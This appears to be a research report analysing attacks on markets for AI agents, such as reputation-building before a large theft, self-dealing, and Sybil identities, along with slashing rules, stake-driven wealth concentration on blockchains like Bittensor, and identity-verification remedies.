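Hu and Rong describe a "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent does small jobs honestly and then cheats on a large one. This attack can cost little to prepare, and how well it works depends on whether the reputation formula accounts for the size of each job.

AgentCity's formula doesn't. After each job, the new score is

w × old score + (1 − w) × result of the latest job

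where scores and results run from 0 to 1 and w determines how slowly the score changes. Suppose w is 0.9. An agent that starts at 0.5 and does 22 jobs perfectly, each worth $10, reaches 0.95. It then accepts a $10,000 job, cheats, and gets a result of 0. Its score falls to 0.86. Even after an adjudicator has caught it stealing $10,000, the agent looks far better than an honest newcomer at 0.5, and its operator might not bother to change its name.

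Weighting each result by the value of the job would correct the score after the theft. The agent would have succeeded on $220 of work out of $10,220, or about 2%. But this doesn't protect the client with the $10,000 job, because the weighted score is still 100% before the theft. That client needs to know that the score is based on only $220 of work.

A market could therefore limit each new job to the total value of the work an agent has already completed. An operator could still double its limit with every job. Starting from $10, it would need 11 jobs to qualify for the $10,000 one, and it would be paid for just over $10,000 of real work along the way. The limit delays the final theft but doesn't make it unprofitable.

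A bond that matches the size of a large job deters cheating on it, whatever the agent's record. A market becomes vulnerable when it rewards a good record with smaller bonds or less checking. AgentCity scales its task bonds to the value at risk, but it relaxes one of its safeguards for trusted agents. Its monitoring module freezes an agent's task when the agent behaves oddly, and several freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop. The stop comes at the third freeze for an agent with a reputation of zero and at the sixth for one with a perfect reputation. This extra tolerance makes sense if alarms about agents with good records are probably false, but an operator that bought its record with $10 jobs gets it too.

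Cheap identities make the attack easier to repeat. An operator can build records under fifty names at once, then steal under one name at a time, dropping each after the theft.

### Posing as client or reviewer

The 22 small jobs don't have to be real. If the operator controls both the client and the worker, it can hire itself, pay itself and approve the result. The worker's bond is safe because only the operator has a reason to complain. The operator loses only the market's fees. At AgentCity's default rates, 2% for the protocol and 1% for an insurance pool, 22 fake jobs at $10 each cost $6.60.

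In AgentCity, agents vote on tasks and compete for them, so an operator would find it harder to hire itself than in a market where clients choose freely. If it managed to, it could profit from fake work, because the treasury pays a premium of up to 25% to agents with high reputations. A top-rated agent with a $10,000 task would get $9,700 after fees plus a premium of $2,425, or $12,125 in total. An operator that had supplied the $10,000 itself would make $2,125 for no work.

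A task bond of any size can't stop an operator from faking a record through self-dealing, because the operator gets the bond back each time. A client that can't rule out self-dealing shouldn't let a record replace more bond than the record would cost to fake. With 3% fees and no premium, faking $10,000 of completed work costs only $300, so that record should replace at most $300 of bond. Higher fees would make records more convincing but also make honest trade more expensive.

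The same operator can pose as the independent reviewers who decide whether the work was good. For results that a program can't verify, AgentCity has three agents do the same task and accepts a result if two of them agree. Ruan and Zhang assume in their central estimate that an honest agent notices a subtle manipulation half the time. The chance that at least one notices is 87.5% with three honest agents and 75% with two. With only one, the detection probability drops to zero, because the other two agents can outvote it even if it notices.

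If three agents are drawn at random and each is willing to collude with a probability of 12%, independently of the others, the chance of two or more colluders among them is about 4%. But an operator can raise the share of colluders in the pool as far as it likes by registering more identities. Suppose the pool contains 50 honest agents and the operator registers 50 of its own. The operator then gets at least two of the three seats half the time. Even if each registration requires a $10,000 stake, the operator gives up only about $480 a week in interest on the 50 deposits.

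Drawing reviewers in proportion to their stake would make splitting a stake across identities useless but, as with votes, would favour the rich. Excluding reviewers with a conflict of interest works only if their identities are known. AgentCity bars people from its human panel if their address is associated with an agent in the case, but anyone with a second address can get around this unless someone has verified who owns it.

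### When one stake backs several services

So far, each bond has covered one job. Letting one deposit cover several would be much cheaper for operators, especially poor ones, because $200 could then cover five jobs that each need a $200 bond. But it would also weaken the deterrent. If cheating gains $100 per job, an operator that cheats on all five gains $500 and loses at most $200.

On a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, operators called validators lock tokens to take part in confirming transactions, and they can lose the tokens for breaking the rules. Restaking allows the same tokens to back other services too, such as bridges that move assets between blockchains. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) analyses how an attacker can reduce its losses under restaking by dividing its stake among several identities. The model does not include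 AI agents, but a deposit that backs several agents or several clients' jobs would raise the same problem.

In the model, attackers can take over a service if they hold a large enough share of the stake behind it. Chitra and colleagues distinguish two ways of splitting:

- In a Type I attack, one identity takes part and the others stay out of it. Suppose an attack needs 100 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and the attacker has 200 ETH. Under one name, it could lose all 200. If it puts 100 ETH under each of two names and attacks with only one, it can lose at most 100.
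- In a Type II attack, several identities take part, and the attacker profits from a rule that calculates the penalty separately for each.

"Marginal" slashing prevents Type I attacks by taking only the stake that the attack needed. Each attacker loses its own stake minus the group's surplus, which is the amount by which the group's stake exceeded what the attack needed. Keeping some stake out of the attack doesn't reduce the penalty, because the surplus was already exempt, and it may reduce the attacker's share of the profit.

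The paper's numerical example shows how the rule fails against Type II attacks. An operator with a stake of 1.5 attacks two services, with one accomplice at each. At the service that determines its penalty, the attackers need a combined stake of 2.33 and have 2.5, a surplus of about 0.17. The rule subtracts this surplus from the operator's stake, so the operator loses 1.33. If the operator splits its stake into identities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, the rule subtracts the same surplus from each, and they lose 0.33, 0.58 and 0.08, for a total of 0.99. Splitting therefore reduces the penalty for the same attack by about a quarter. Eight equal identities would lose only about 0.17 in total.

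"Multiplicative" slashing takes the same fraction of every attacker's stake. In the example the fraction is about 93%, so the operator loses 1.40 whether it appears as one identity or as eight. Chitra and colleagues call this property identity invariance. It also explains why an operator gains nothing by splitting into several identities when task bonds are strictly proportional to value.

Whether multiplicative slashing also prevents Type I attacks depends on the size of the profit and how the attackers divide it. If the operator attacks with 1.4 and keeps 0.1 out, its penalty falls from 1.40 to 1.36 and its accomplices pay more, but it also gets a smaller share of the profit. When each service yields a profit of 2 and the attackers divide it in proportion to their stakes, the operator does better by attacking with its full stake. Chitra and colleagues prove that, with one service and this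 way of dividing the profit, holding stake back never improves a profitable attack. With two services, their proof requires the profits to be large enough.

"Sybil-proof" in this sense means only that splitting doesn't make the attack more profitable. The attack can still be profitable under a single name, as in the example, where the operator nets about 1.0.

| Slashing rule | Type I: some identities stay out | Type II: several identities attack |
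|---|---|---|
| Whole stake of each attacker | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Marginal | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Multiplicative | Resistant under some conditions | Resistant |

The paper's main result is that no slashing rule can prevent both types of attack in every case. This holds for rules that never take more than an attacker's stake and that leave the attackers with too little to keep control of the service. Such a rule must be identity-invariant to prevent Type II attacks. But under an identity-invariant rule, an operator that attacks two services with different penalty rates pays the higher rate on all the stake it commits, so it can sometimes save more in penalties by holding some stake back than it loses in profit.

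The proof of that last step seems to contain a mistake. It requires a large profit at the second service, but in the paper's formula a larger profit there makes holding back less attractive. The argument works if the penalty rate is higher than what the last bit of stake earns at both services combined, so the conclusion is probably right. The conclusion applies to the worst case, and a particular market may never meet the conditions.

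Splitting a stake among several identities can help an attacker when some services are much easier targets than others. Chitra and colleagues compare an attacker that makes one attempt with its whole stake against one that divides the stake among several identities, each of which tries a randomly chosen service. If all services are about equally hard to attack, splitting only makes each attempt weaker. They prove this for attackers whose stake is already large compared with what a typical service requires. Suppose instead that half the services need a stake of 10 and half need 100, and the attacker has 50. One identity with the whole stake succeeds only if it picks an easy service, which is a 50% chance. Five identities with 10 each have a 97% chance that at least one picks an easy service. Markets for AI agents would probably be uneven in this way, since some clients check their results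 carefully and others barely check them.

A service can make Type II attacks harder by approving each new identity before it can take part. EigenLayer, a large restaking system on Ethereum, can require this approval under its updated rules. Chitra and colleagues note that their impossibility result still holds even with approval lists, because an attacker may have several approved identities. They suggest combining such lists with other measures, such as penalties that change over time, to reduce the number of cases in which holding stake back is profitable.

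## Do stake requirements favour wealthy agents?

Hu and Rong warn that stake "may favor wealthy agents", where the wealth is the operator's. A firm with $3 million can post bonds for a mediocre agent, while a student with $150 may have built an excellent one that never gets a job because the student can't afford the bond.

### How money helps

A minimum stake shuts out anyone who can't post it. The student with $150, for example, can't take a job that requires a $200 bond. Among operators who can pay, the richer ones may also grow faster. Suppose each job earns $20 and every operator reinvests its profits. An operator with $2,000 can do ten jobs at once, so it earns $200 in the first round, enough for an eleventh bond. An operator with $200 also earns 10% in the first round, but it needs ten rounds to afford a second bond. After ten rounds the first has $5,120 and the second has $400, so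 a tenfold difference has grown to almost thirteenfold.

Locking up the same stake also costs wealthy operators less. If a $10,000 registration stake is locked for a year, an operator using savings might give up 5% in interest, or $500, while one that has to borrow at 30% would pay $3,000.

A large operator can spread the risk of a mistaken verdict over many jobs. Suppose each job requires a $200 bond and earns $20 in profit, and adjudicators wrongly slash an honest worker's bond in 1% of jobs. Every operator then loses an average of $2 per job. An operator that does a thousand jobs can expect to lose about $2,000 of its $20,000 in profits, and can treat this as a business expense. An operator with enough money for only one bond needs ten jobs to earn a second, and has almost a 10% chance of losing the first before then. A rich operator can also afford to drag out a dispute until a poorer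 opponent gives up.

Stake-weighted influence favours the rich directly, whatever the interest rate or the number of mistaken verdicts.

Whether a $200 penalty deters a millionaire less than a student depends on what the operator gains by cheating. If the gain is $100 in cash, the millionaire cares as little about the gain as about the penalty. Suppose adjudicators catch half of all cheats and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to an operator, a common assumption in economics. A stake of about $200 then deters the millionaire. A slightly smaller stake, $175, deters an operator that would have $300 after honest work, because that operator fears the risk more.

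The wealth bias becomes very large when the gain isn't money, for instance when an operator wants to sabotage a rival out of spite. An operator with $300 loses two-thirds of its wealth if it forfeits a $200 stake. To hurt an operator with $3 million as much, the stake would have to be $2 million.

Many legal systems deal with this problem through "day fines", which depend on the offender's wealth. *Fines for Unequal Societies* (2024), a study of 196 countries, found that a quarter of them use day fines for moderate, non-monetary violations. In its model, uniform fines work best for minor harm, day fines for moderate harm, and non-monetary sanctions for serious harm. A market for agents could similarly demand larger stakes from richer operators. But the case for day fines weakens as wealth becomes more expensive to verify, and operators can hide their wealth by splitting it among many wallets.

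### Do stake rewards make the rich richer?

Some systems pay participants for staking, and critics argue that the payments compound. Proof-of-stake blockchains are the best-studied case. For each new block, the network picks a validator at random, with probability equal to its share of the stake, and pays it in new coins. Those coins add to its stake and raise its chance of being picked for the next block.

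In *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018) argue that adding block rewards to stake leads to "dramatic concentration of wealth". They imagine that Bitcoin had used proof of stake from the start, with an initial pool of 50 coins and a reward of 50 coins per block. A party that starts with a third of the pool has a one-in-three chance of winning the first block. If it wins, its share rises to two-thirds, and if it loses, its share falls to one-sixth. Later rewards change the share less because the pool has grown, so early luck is hard to reverse. In the long run, the party has a 39% chance of holding less than a tenth of the coins and a 9% chance of holding more than nine-tenths.

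Roşu and Saleh (2020) conclude in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* that the rich don't always get richer under proof of stake. A rich investor wins more often than a poor one, but its share also falls further each time it loses, and the two effects cancel out on average. This holds even in the Bitcoin example, where a party that starts with a one-third share has a one-third chance of owning two-thirds and a two-thirds chance of owning one-sixth, which average out to one-third.

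Roşu and Saleh and Fanti and colleagues both use the Pólya urn model, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with more balls of the same colour. Both papers derive that the expected share never changes. They differ partly in what they consider a fair result. Roşu and Saleh emphasise the average, while Fanti and colleagues care about how far shares can stray from it.

They also consider different starting conditions. If an investor starts with a share π, and the initial pool is N times the size of each reward, the variance of its final share under constant rewards is

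π(1 − π) / (N + 1)

In the Bitcoin example, N is 1 and the standard deviation is 33 percentage points. If the initial pool were 2,000 times the reward, the standard deviation would be about one point. A system that starts with a small pool and pays large rewards can therefore turn early luck into lasting wealth, while people in a system with a large initial pool mostly keep the shares they start with.

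Fanti and colleagues propose rewards that grow in proportion to the pool. In their example, this reduces the variance in shares after 1,000 blocks to a tenth of what constant rewards produce, with the same total paid out. Roşu and Saleh confirm that this schedule is best over a fixed period, but show that the variance keeps rising if rewards continue to grow at that pace, whereas constant rewards let the shares settle.

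Roşu and Saleh add that poor investors have more stable shares than rich ones. The variance for an investor who starts with 1% of the coins is only 11% of the variance for one who starts with 10%. Relative to initial holdings, however, the smaller investor's standard deviation is about 3.3 times as large. Measuring shares in relative terms may explain why Tang (2022), in *Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol*, reaches the gloomier conclusion that large investors' shares are stable while smaller ones may be volatile or even shrink to zero.

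The average share also stays constant only under conditions that poor operators are less likely to meet. In the basic model, investors keep all their coins and stake their rewards. Roşu and Saleh extend the result to investors who trade, if they don't mind risk. But if the supply grows by 10% a year, an operator that starts with 1% and spends its rewards on rent will have only 0.39% after ten years. *Equilibrium Staking Levels in a Proof-of-Stake Blockchain*, by John, Rivera and Saleh, similarly describes block rewards as a transfer from investors with short horizons to those with long ones.

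The basic model also leaves out running costs. A validator that has to check AI work may need an expensive server, whatever its stake. If stakes earn 10% a year and the server costs $1,000 a year, an operator with $10,000 makes no profit, while one with $1 million earns 9.9% after costs, so wealthier operators' money grows faster on average.

Data from blockchains fit the constant-share result fairly well. Irresberger and Yang (2023), in *Coin concentration of Proof-of-Stake blockchains*, counted who produced millions of blocks on four networks. On NxT, one of the four, concentration rose sharply as the number of producers fell from over 300 to just under 200, but the producer with the largest share at the start had about the same share near the end. Concentration tended to jump when producers joined or left, whereas compounding would have raised it gradually. The data can't show why producers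 left, and small ones may have left because they couldn't cover their costs. The study counted addresses, so it would miss an operator that spread its stake across several.

*Capital Concentration and Class Immobility in Proof-of-Stake Validator Economies*, a self-published study of five other networks by Katara and Kumar, reports that rewards were much less equal, with Gini coefficients from 0.66 to 0.81, and that small validators rarely moved up. These findings don't contradict Roşu and Saleh, because if everyone's expected share stays constant, small validators stay small on average.

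For a market in AI services, the more serious problem may be that richer agents stay ahead of better ones, which is not what clients would want. In *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization*, Ferraioli, Penna and colleagues (2025) study systems that select a winner each round by a fixed mix of capability and accumulated stake, then pay the winner in more stake. Early imbalances persist, and with a moderate weight on capability, the most capable participant may end up with a negligible share of the stake. Ferraioli and colleagues expect the same in markets that assign tasks by reputation, because past wins improve the chances of future ones. Their model assumes that everyone knows how capable each participant is, but most clients know less than that.

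### Stake and pay on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. In March 2026 it had 128 active subnets, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Each subnet is a separate market for one kind of task, such as generating text or scraping data. Miners do the work and validators score it. Each group gets 41% of the subnet's newly issued tokens, and the subnet's owner gets the other 18%.

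Stake on Bittensor mainly gives validators influence over miners' pay. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a subnet's stake. The largest gives a miner a score of 0.2 and the other two give it 0.9. The protocol caps each score at the highest level that validators with at least half the stake support, which is 0.2 here, so the two smaller validators can't raise the miner's pay. If the largest validator gave 0.9 and the others gave 0.2, the 0.9 would stand and the miner's weighted average would be 0.62. Validators also earn more if they have more stake and if their scores agree with the consensus.

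Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and the best-paid 1% received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

Rewards were much more unequal among validators, who judge the work, than among miners, who do it, with average Gini coefficients of 0.98 and 0.53. In the average subnet, the top 1% of validators received 68% of validator rewards. Since validators get 41% of new tokens, this was about 28 of every 100 tokens issued, although these validators may have had to share them with people who lent them stake.

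To find out whether money or good work determined pay, Lui and Sun calculated the correlations between stake, rewards and performance scores within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance score and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
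| Stake and performance score | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

Stake predicted pay better than the performance score did, for both miners and validators. This is hardly surprising for validators, because the formula multiplies their influence by their stake. Their performance score is also a doubtful measure of quality, because it measures their agreement with other validators. A validator that correctly spots a bad miner before the others do would score poorly.

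The result for miners is more striking but harder to interpret. Large stakes went with high pay more reliably than good performance scores did, and Lui and Sun conclude that a miner's own stake drives its earnings. It isn't clear that it does, because the pay formula in their appendix doesn't include the miner's stake, only that of the validators who score the miner. Miners that earned a lot may have kept their tokens staked, in which case the high pay came first. The performance scores also come from validators, so the study has no independent measure of whether a miner's work was good.

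The data could also overstate concentration, because a validator's stake can include money from many small holders, or understate it, because one owner may have several wallets. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, a company in the same field, and they use the findings to argue for changes to Bittensor's rules. Their data end the day before a major upgrade changed how the network values its subnets, so the figures may not describe Bittensor today.

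The study offers some evidence against runaway compounding. Concentration was lower in older subnets (its correlation with age was −0.59) and in subnets with more wallets. This comparison is between different subnets and doesn't follow each one over time, but it suggests that new participants can dilute the advantage of early ones.

### Other people's money

Favouring operators with money can also be reasonable. A client that could lose $10,000 has good reason to prefer an operator that can repay $10,000. Fines after the fact can't guarantee this. In a 1991 model of fines by the economists Polinsky and Shavell, nobody can pay more than they own, so an operator with $50 would lose only $50 to a $10,000 fine. A stake ensures that the money exists before the work starts, though the client still needs a rule, like AgentBond's, that pays it the slashed stake. A large stake also doesn't show that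 an operator is skilled, and among Bittensor miners, stakes and performance scores have almost no correlation.

A poor but competent operator might be able to borrow its stake. Suppose a lender puts up $200 bonds for operators it knows nothing about. If a tenth of them cheat, and adjudicators slash the bonds of half the cheats and mistakenly slash those of 1% of the honest operators, the lender loses 5.9% of its bonds. It has to charge $11.80 per job to break even. An honest operator using its own money loses only $2 per job on average. The honest borrower pays $9.80 more, almost half of its $20 profit, because the lender can't distinguish it from the cheats.

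The loan also weakens the deterrent. If the borrower can abandon both its identity and its debt, it loses only the loan fee when its bond is slashed. More borrowers will then cheat, and the lender will have to charge honest borrowers even more. If the lender required borrowers to provide a fifth of each bond themselves, a borrower with a $200 bond would still risk only $40 to gain $100 by cheating. Raising the borrower's own contribution to $200 would require a $1,000 bond, and an operator with $200 could have posted the original bond without a loan.

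Lenders can solve this problem by identifying borrowers, checking their agents' work and pursuing unpaid debts. They have a strong incentive to do this because their own money is at risk. The market then depends on lenders to vouch for operators, much as it would depend on a trusted authority. If only a few lenders have enough money and information to do this well, they can set the fees and decide which operators can work.

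Delegation avoids some of these difficulties because the money's owner expects a return rather than repayment. On Bittensor, TAO holders can place their tokens behind a validator, which takes a commission on the reward and splits the rest in proportion to stake. Suppose a validator with 50 TAO attracts another 950, and the combined stake earns 10 TAO. With a 10% commission, the validator keeps 1 TAO plus 0.45 TAO as its share of the remaining 9. It earns 2.9% on its own tokens, while the delegators earn 0.9% on theirs. A skilled validator with little money can therefore earn a living if delegators recognise its skill.

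However, delegators also have reasons to choose the biggest validators. Fanti and colleagues calculate how much joining a reward-sharing pool reduces the variance of an investor's share. For an investor with 1% of the stake, a pool with 5% cuts the variance by a factor of about 5, and a pool with 20% cuts it by a factor of about 25. The bigger pool is safer, so it attracts more money and grows further. Before the 2025 upgrade, Bittensor's 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets, which gave them power over markets where they might do no work themselves.

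Delegation can also make a system look more equal than it is. On EOS, the fourth blockchain Irresberger and Yang studied, token holders vote for 21 delegates who produce equal numbers of blocks. The Gini coefficient for block production was mostly between 0.05 and 0.2, far lower than on NxT. But the coefficient measures equality among the elected delegates, and the votes that elect them depend on stake.

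Insurance can also help an operator that can't afford a large loss. But if the policy pays for every slashing, the operator can cheat at the insurer's expense. In the broker's example, a stake of exactly $200 deters cheating only if the operator bears the whole loss, so even partial cover for proven misconduct would make cheating profitable. If the policy pays only for wrongful slashings, the insurer has to identify the adjudicator's mistakes.

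Insurance works better for accidental damage beyond the stake, and Hu and Rong mention insurance pools as a supplement to slashing for this purpose. Suppose an agent's honest mistake could cost a client $10,000. The operator could post $200 and insure the other $9,800. If the insurer expects such a mistake in one job out of a thousand, it needs to charge about $9.80 per job, plus its own costs. A more careful agent would pay less, even if its operator had little money. But the insurer has to recognise operators after a claim, or a careless one could return under a new name and pay the same premium as everybody else. Insurance also wouldn't deter an agent from stealing the $10,000, because its operator would still risk only $200.

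## Can influence depend less on wealth without inviting Sybil attacks?

Influence can depend less on wealth without inviting Sybil attacks, but only if the market has some information about who is behind each identity. If a rule uses only the stake under each identity, any discount for large stakes rewards an operator for splitting a large stake across several identities.

### Three ways to count $100

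Suppose a market converts each identity's stake into a weight, which sets how many votes the identity gets or how often clients see it. An operator with $100 can stake it all under one identity or stake $1 under each of 100 identities.

| Weight of an identity | $100 under one name | $1 under each of 100 names |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of stake | 10 | 100 |
| Stake | 100 | 100 |
| Stake squared | 10,000 | 100 |

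The square-root rule looks like a good way to restrain the rich. If everybody used one name, an operator with $10,000 would have ten times the weight of an operator with $100, rather than a hundred times. But an operator that spreads a stake s over n names gets

n × √(s/n) = √(ns)

so every new name adds weight. With 10,000 names holding one cent each, the same $100 would have a weight of 1,000, while an honest operator with $100 under one name would still have 10. The advantage passes from people with money to people with many names, and people with money can make up names too.

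Under the linear rule, weight is proportional to stake, so splitting a stake across several identities doesn't change its total weight. Under the squared rule, splitting reduces total weight and pooling increases it. Two operators with $100 each have a weight of 10,000 apiece, or 20,000 together, but they would have 40,000 if they put their $200 under one name. The squared rule favours the rich even more than the linear one does.

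### What the axioms rule out

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked whether any other rule could do better. They studied Bitcoin miners, whose computers compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds a block of transactions and earns a reward. In their model, an allocation rule takes each miner's computing power (h₁, h₂ and so on) and gives each miner an expected share of a single reward. The mathematics is the same if h is a stake and the reward is influence.

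They consider rules that meet five conditions:

- Non-negativity: no miner ever has to pay.
- Strong budget balance: the shares add up to exactly 1.
- Symmetry: a miner's share depends on the amounts of computing power and not on anybody's name.
- Sybil-proofness: if a miner replaces itself with several identities that have no more power in total, their combined share is no larger than its old one.
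- Weak collusion-proofness: if several miners merge into one and divide the proceeds in proportion to what each contributed, at least one of them is no better off than before.

Only one rule meets all five, and it is the proportional one:

share of miner i = hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

The proof starts with miners of equal size. If ten miners each have one unit of power, symmetry and budget balance give each of them a tenth. Suppose instead that one miner holds three of the ten units under a single name. If its share were below three-tenths, it could split into three names and collect three-tenths. If its share were above three-tenths, three of the original ten miners could all gain by merging. Its share must therefore be exactly three-tenths. The same argument extends the result to a second large miner, a third, and so on.

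Only the splitting half of this argument matters for wealth bias, and it doesn't rely on collusion-proofness. Even a market that tolerated pooling therefore couldn't give one large operator among many small ones less than its proportional share. Dropping collusion-proofness allows the squared rule, which meets the other four conditions, but a market can use the square-root rule only if it drops Sybil-proofness.

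Holding back part of the reward doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues also allow shares that add up to less than 1, and require that no merger benefits one member without hurting another. The only rules left multiply everyone's proportional share by a common factor, which can depend on the total power in the system, so an operator with a hundred times the stake still gets a hundred times the reward.

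Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, reach a similar conclusion from three axioms: miners are anonymous, they gain nothing by consolidating, and they gain nothing by creating fake identities. Any protocol with these properties must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin, so a protocol with a different scheme must give up some decentralisation.

But both papers find that no rule works if miners dislike risk. In the version that Chen and colleagues prove, each reward goes entirely to one winner. Two small miners would rather get half a reward twice as often, so they pool. Paying every miner a fixed fraction of each reward removes the randomness and makes the proportional rule work again.

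Operators may pool their votes even under a linear rule, because moving from 49% to 51% of the votes can be worth more than all the earlier gains. Chen and colleagues' theorem also covers only one block at a time, so it doesn't address how stakes grow over many rounds. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) extends the proportional rule to payments for all the blocks that a party contributes, but its purpose is to study whether participants follow the protocol.

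Two of the conditions suggest ways out. Non-negativity excludes fees, and symmetry excludes any knowledge of whose names they are.

### Charging for each identity

Suppose the market keeps the square-root rule and charges a non-refundable fee c for each identity. Neither axiomatic paper covers this case, and the calculation here is this report's own.

An operator with a budget s that registers n identities pays nc in fees. It can then stake s/n − c under each name, for a total weight of

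W = n × √(s/n − c) = √(ns − cn²)

The expression under the root is largest where its derivative, s − 2cn, is zero. The best number of identities is therefore

n = s/(2c)

which leaves a stake of exactly c under each name. Half the budget goes on fees, and the total weight is

W = s/(2c) × √c = s/(2√c)

This is linear in s, so total weight is again proportional to wealth. With a $5 fee per identity, an operator with $100 does best with ten identities, paying $50 in fees and staking $5 on each identity for a total weight of about 22. An operator with $10,000 does best with a thousand identities and gets a total weight of about 2,236, exactly a hundred times as much.

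The poorest operators do worse than under a linear rule. An operator with $6 can buy one identity and stake $1 on it, which gives it 0.17 of weight per dollar, compared with 0.22 for richer operators. An operator with $5 or less gets no weight. A higher fee reduces everyone's weight and shuts out more operators, but those who can afford several identities still have influence in proportion to their money.

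The same thing happens under any rule that discounts large stakes. An operator can work out which stake per identity gives the most weight per dollar, including the fee, and then split all their money among identities with that stake. Twice the money funds twice as many identities. If each identity has one vote and costs $5, $100 buys 20 votes and $10,000 buys 2,000. A refundable minimum stake has the same effect. With a $25 minimum and the square-root rule, $100 has a weight of 20 and $10,000 has 2,000.

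Making the first identity free and charging only for additional ones would work. A poor operator would then pay nothing, while a rich one would find it expensive to create many identities. But this requires a way to tell when two identities belong to the same operator.

Such knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a market applies the square root to each person's total stake, and a rich operator gets around this by paying other people $50 each to use their names. By the same kind of calculation, an operator with $10,000 would rent about a hundred names and get a weight of about 711, seven times what it would have under its own name. With free names and a $1 minimum stake, it could get 10,000. An operator with less than $100 would gain nothing by renting names.

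### Verified owners

The most direct approach is to require proof of ownership, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. A market with a directory of verified owners could add up the stakes of all of an operator's agents before taking the square root. It could also extend one agent's penalty to the operator's other agents, so that abandoning an agent with a bad reputation would no longer help.

The remaining weakness is that the owner can be a company. In many countries, setting up a company takes only a few forms and a modest fee, so a directory that accepts companies without checking who controls them only raises the price of an identity. To do better, it has to trace companies back to people, who may live in different countries and use nominees. Tomašev and colleagues evidently don't expect ownership records to catch everything, because they also want the market to search its transactions for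 circular payments and for price-fixing among supposedly independent agents.

Verification reduces privacy, since somebody has to keep a record of who owns which agent. A firm may not want its competitors to know which agents are buying on its behalf. The directory could keep the names secret and publish only which agents have the same owner, but anyone who identified the owner of one agent would then know who owned the others. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed standard, ERC-8126, under which agents would go through several layers of verification. It would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. They can hide the owner's documents from clients, but somebody still has to check that the documents are genuine. The technology is also new, and only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that Xia and colleagues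 count as directly concerned with AI agents were final.

Verification also excludes people without accepted documents and gives the directory a great deal of power. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to respond to a breach of trust quickly and automatically, possibly by revoking an agent's credentials, freezing its stake and flagging its entire transaction history for review. If the directory makes a mistake or a government pressures it, an honest operator could lose its whole business at once. These drawbacks are acceptable in a closed market for dangerous tasks, but harder to justify in a market for $5 translations.

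### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood aims to give each human exactly one credential without necessarily recording who they are. Some systems scan people's irises and compare each scan with earlier ones. Others ask people to attend meetings held everywhere at the same time, so that nobody can attend two. Each person can then have one vote, so wealth need not matter.

These systems escape Douceur's result by testing for something that everybody has in equal amounts, since even a rich person has only one body.

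Software has no such resource. If an agent is copied, nothing about the copies themselves makes one of them the true participant. Puzzles that separate people from programs don't help either, because programs are supposed to take part in the market. Personhood can therefore limit the number of owners but not the number of agents. A person with a hundred agents could attach the same credential to all of them, and the market would count them as one voter.

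Giving each credential one vote works less well when the owner is a firm. A company with 1,000 employees could ask each of them for a credential and get 1,000 votes, while a sole trader with an equally good agent would have one. Refusing credentials from employees would require finding out who works for whom.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. With human accounts, a buyer might still need the seller to do things, but an agent with the key can act under the credential at any hour without the seller's involvement. Requiring people to renew their credentials in person would make them more expensive to rent, but would also make the system more tiresome for everyone.

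A well-designed credential can protect privacy better than a legal name, because it can prove that a person is unique without revealing who they are. But people who enrol with an iris scan have to trust the scanner's operator, and so does everyone else, because a dishonest operator could invent people. Scanners are also not available everywhere, enrolment meetings exclude people who can't travel, and biometric tests sometimes wrongly reject someone as a duplicate.

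### Caps on operators and clusters

A market could also cap each operator's influence, for instance at 2% of the votes, whatever its stake. A cap is easier to explain than a square root and affects only the largest operators. But capping operators requires the same ownership records. If the market capped identities instead, an operator with 20% of the stake could avoid the limit by splitting its stake evenly among ten identities.

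Some markets might settle for guessing which wallets share an owner. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first funder, and a market could apply its cap to each group. Participants would not need documents or permission to join.

A cap based on these guesses is meant for a single operator, but it would also apply to unrelated customers of the same exchange. If 5,000 of them shared the cap, each would get 1/5,000 of it. Most wallets in the study belonged to people who had no reason to hide their connections. A cap would give attackers a reason, so the method would probably catch fewer of them. In the fee formula, c would become the cost of a new funding route, which is likely to be low.

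With caps on clusters, someone also has to choose the clustering method and hear complaints. Attackers can test their wallets against a public method, but if the method is secret, honest operators can't tell why they have lost influence. The clustering works only because anyone can follow money on a public blockchain, so operators who pay for privacy would look suspicious.

### Trust that follows relationships

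Another family of methods limits how much trust can pass along each link between participants who have dealt with one another, rather than trying to count operators. An attacker who creates any number of names still can't make honest participants trust them.

The simplest version scores an agent by maximum flow, which is the most trust that can pass from the client to the agent without any link carrying more than its capacity. Suppose a client has a $10 link to an attacker, who creates a hundred identities and gives each a $1 million link. If no other path leads from the client to those identities, none of them can score more than $10 with that client, because all the trust has to pass through the $10 link.

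However, each of the hundred fake identities can score $10, so a client that used the score as a spending limit could lose $10 a hundred times. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, use this weakness to argue for a stricter definition of Sybil-proofness. They call an attack "strongly beneficial" if adding fake identities can raise its profit relative to its cost without limit. Maximum flow counts as Sybil-proof under earlier definitions because no fake identity scores higher than the attacker, but it fails the stricter definition because the fake identities' scores add up.

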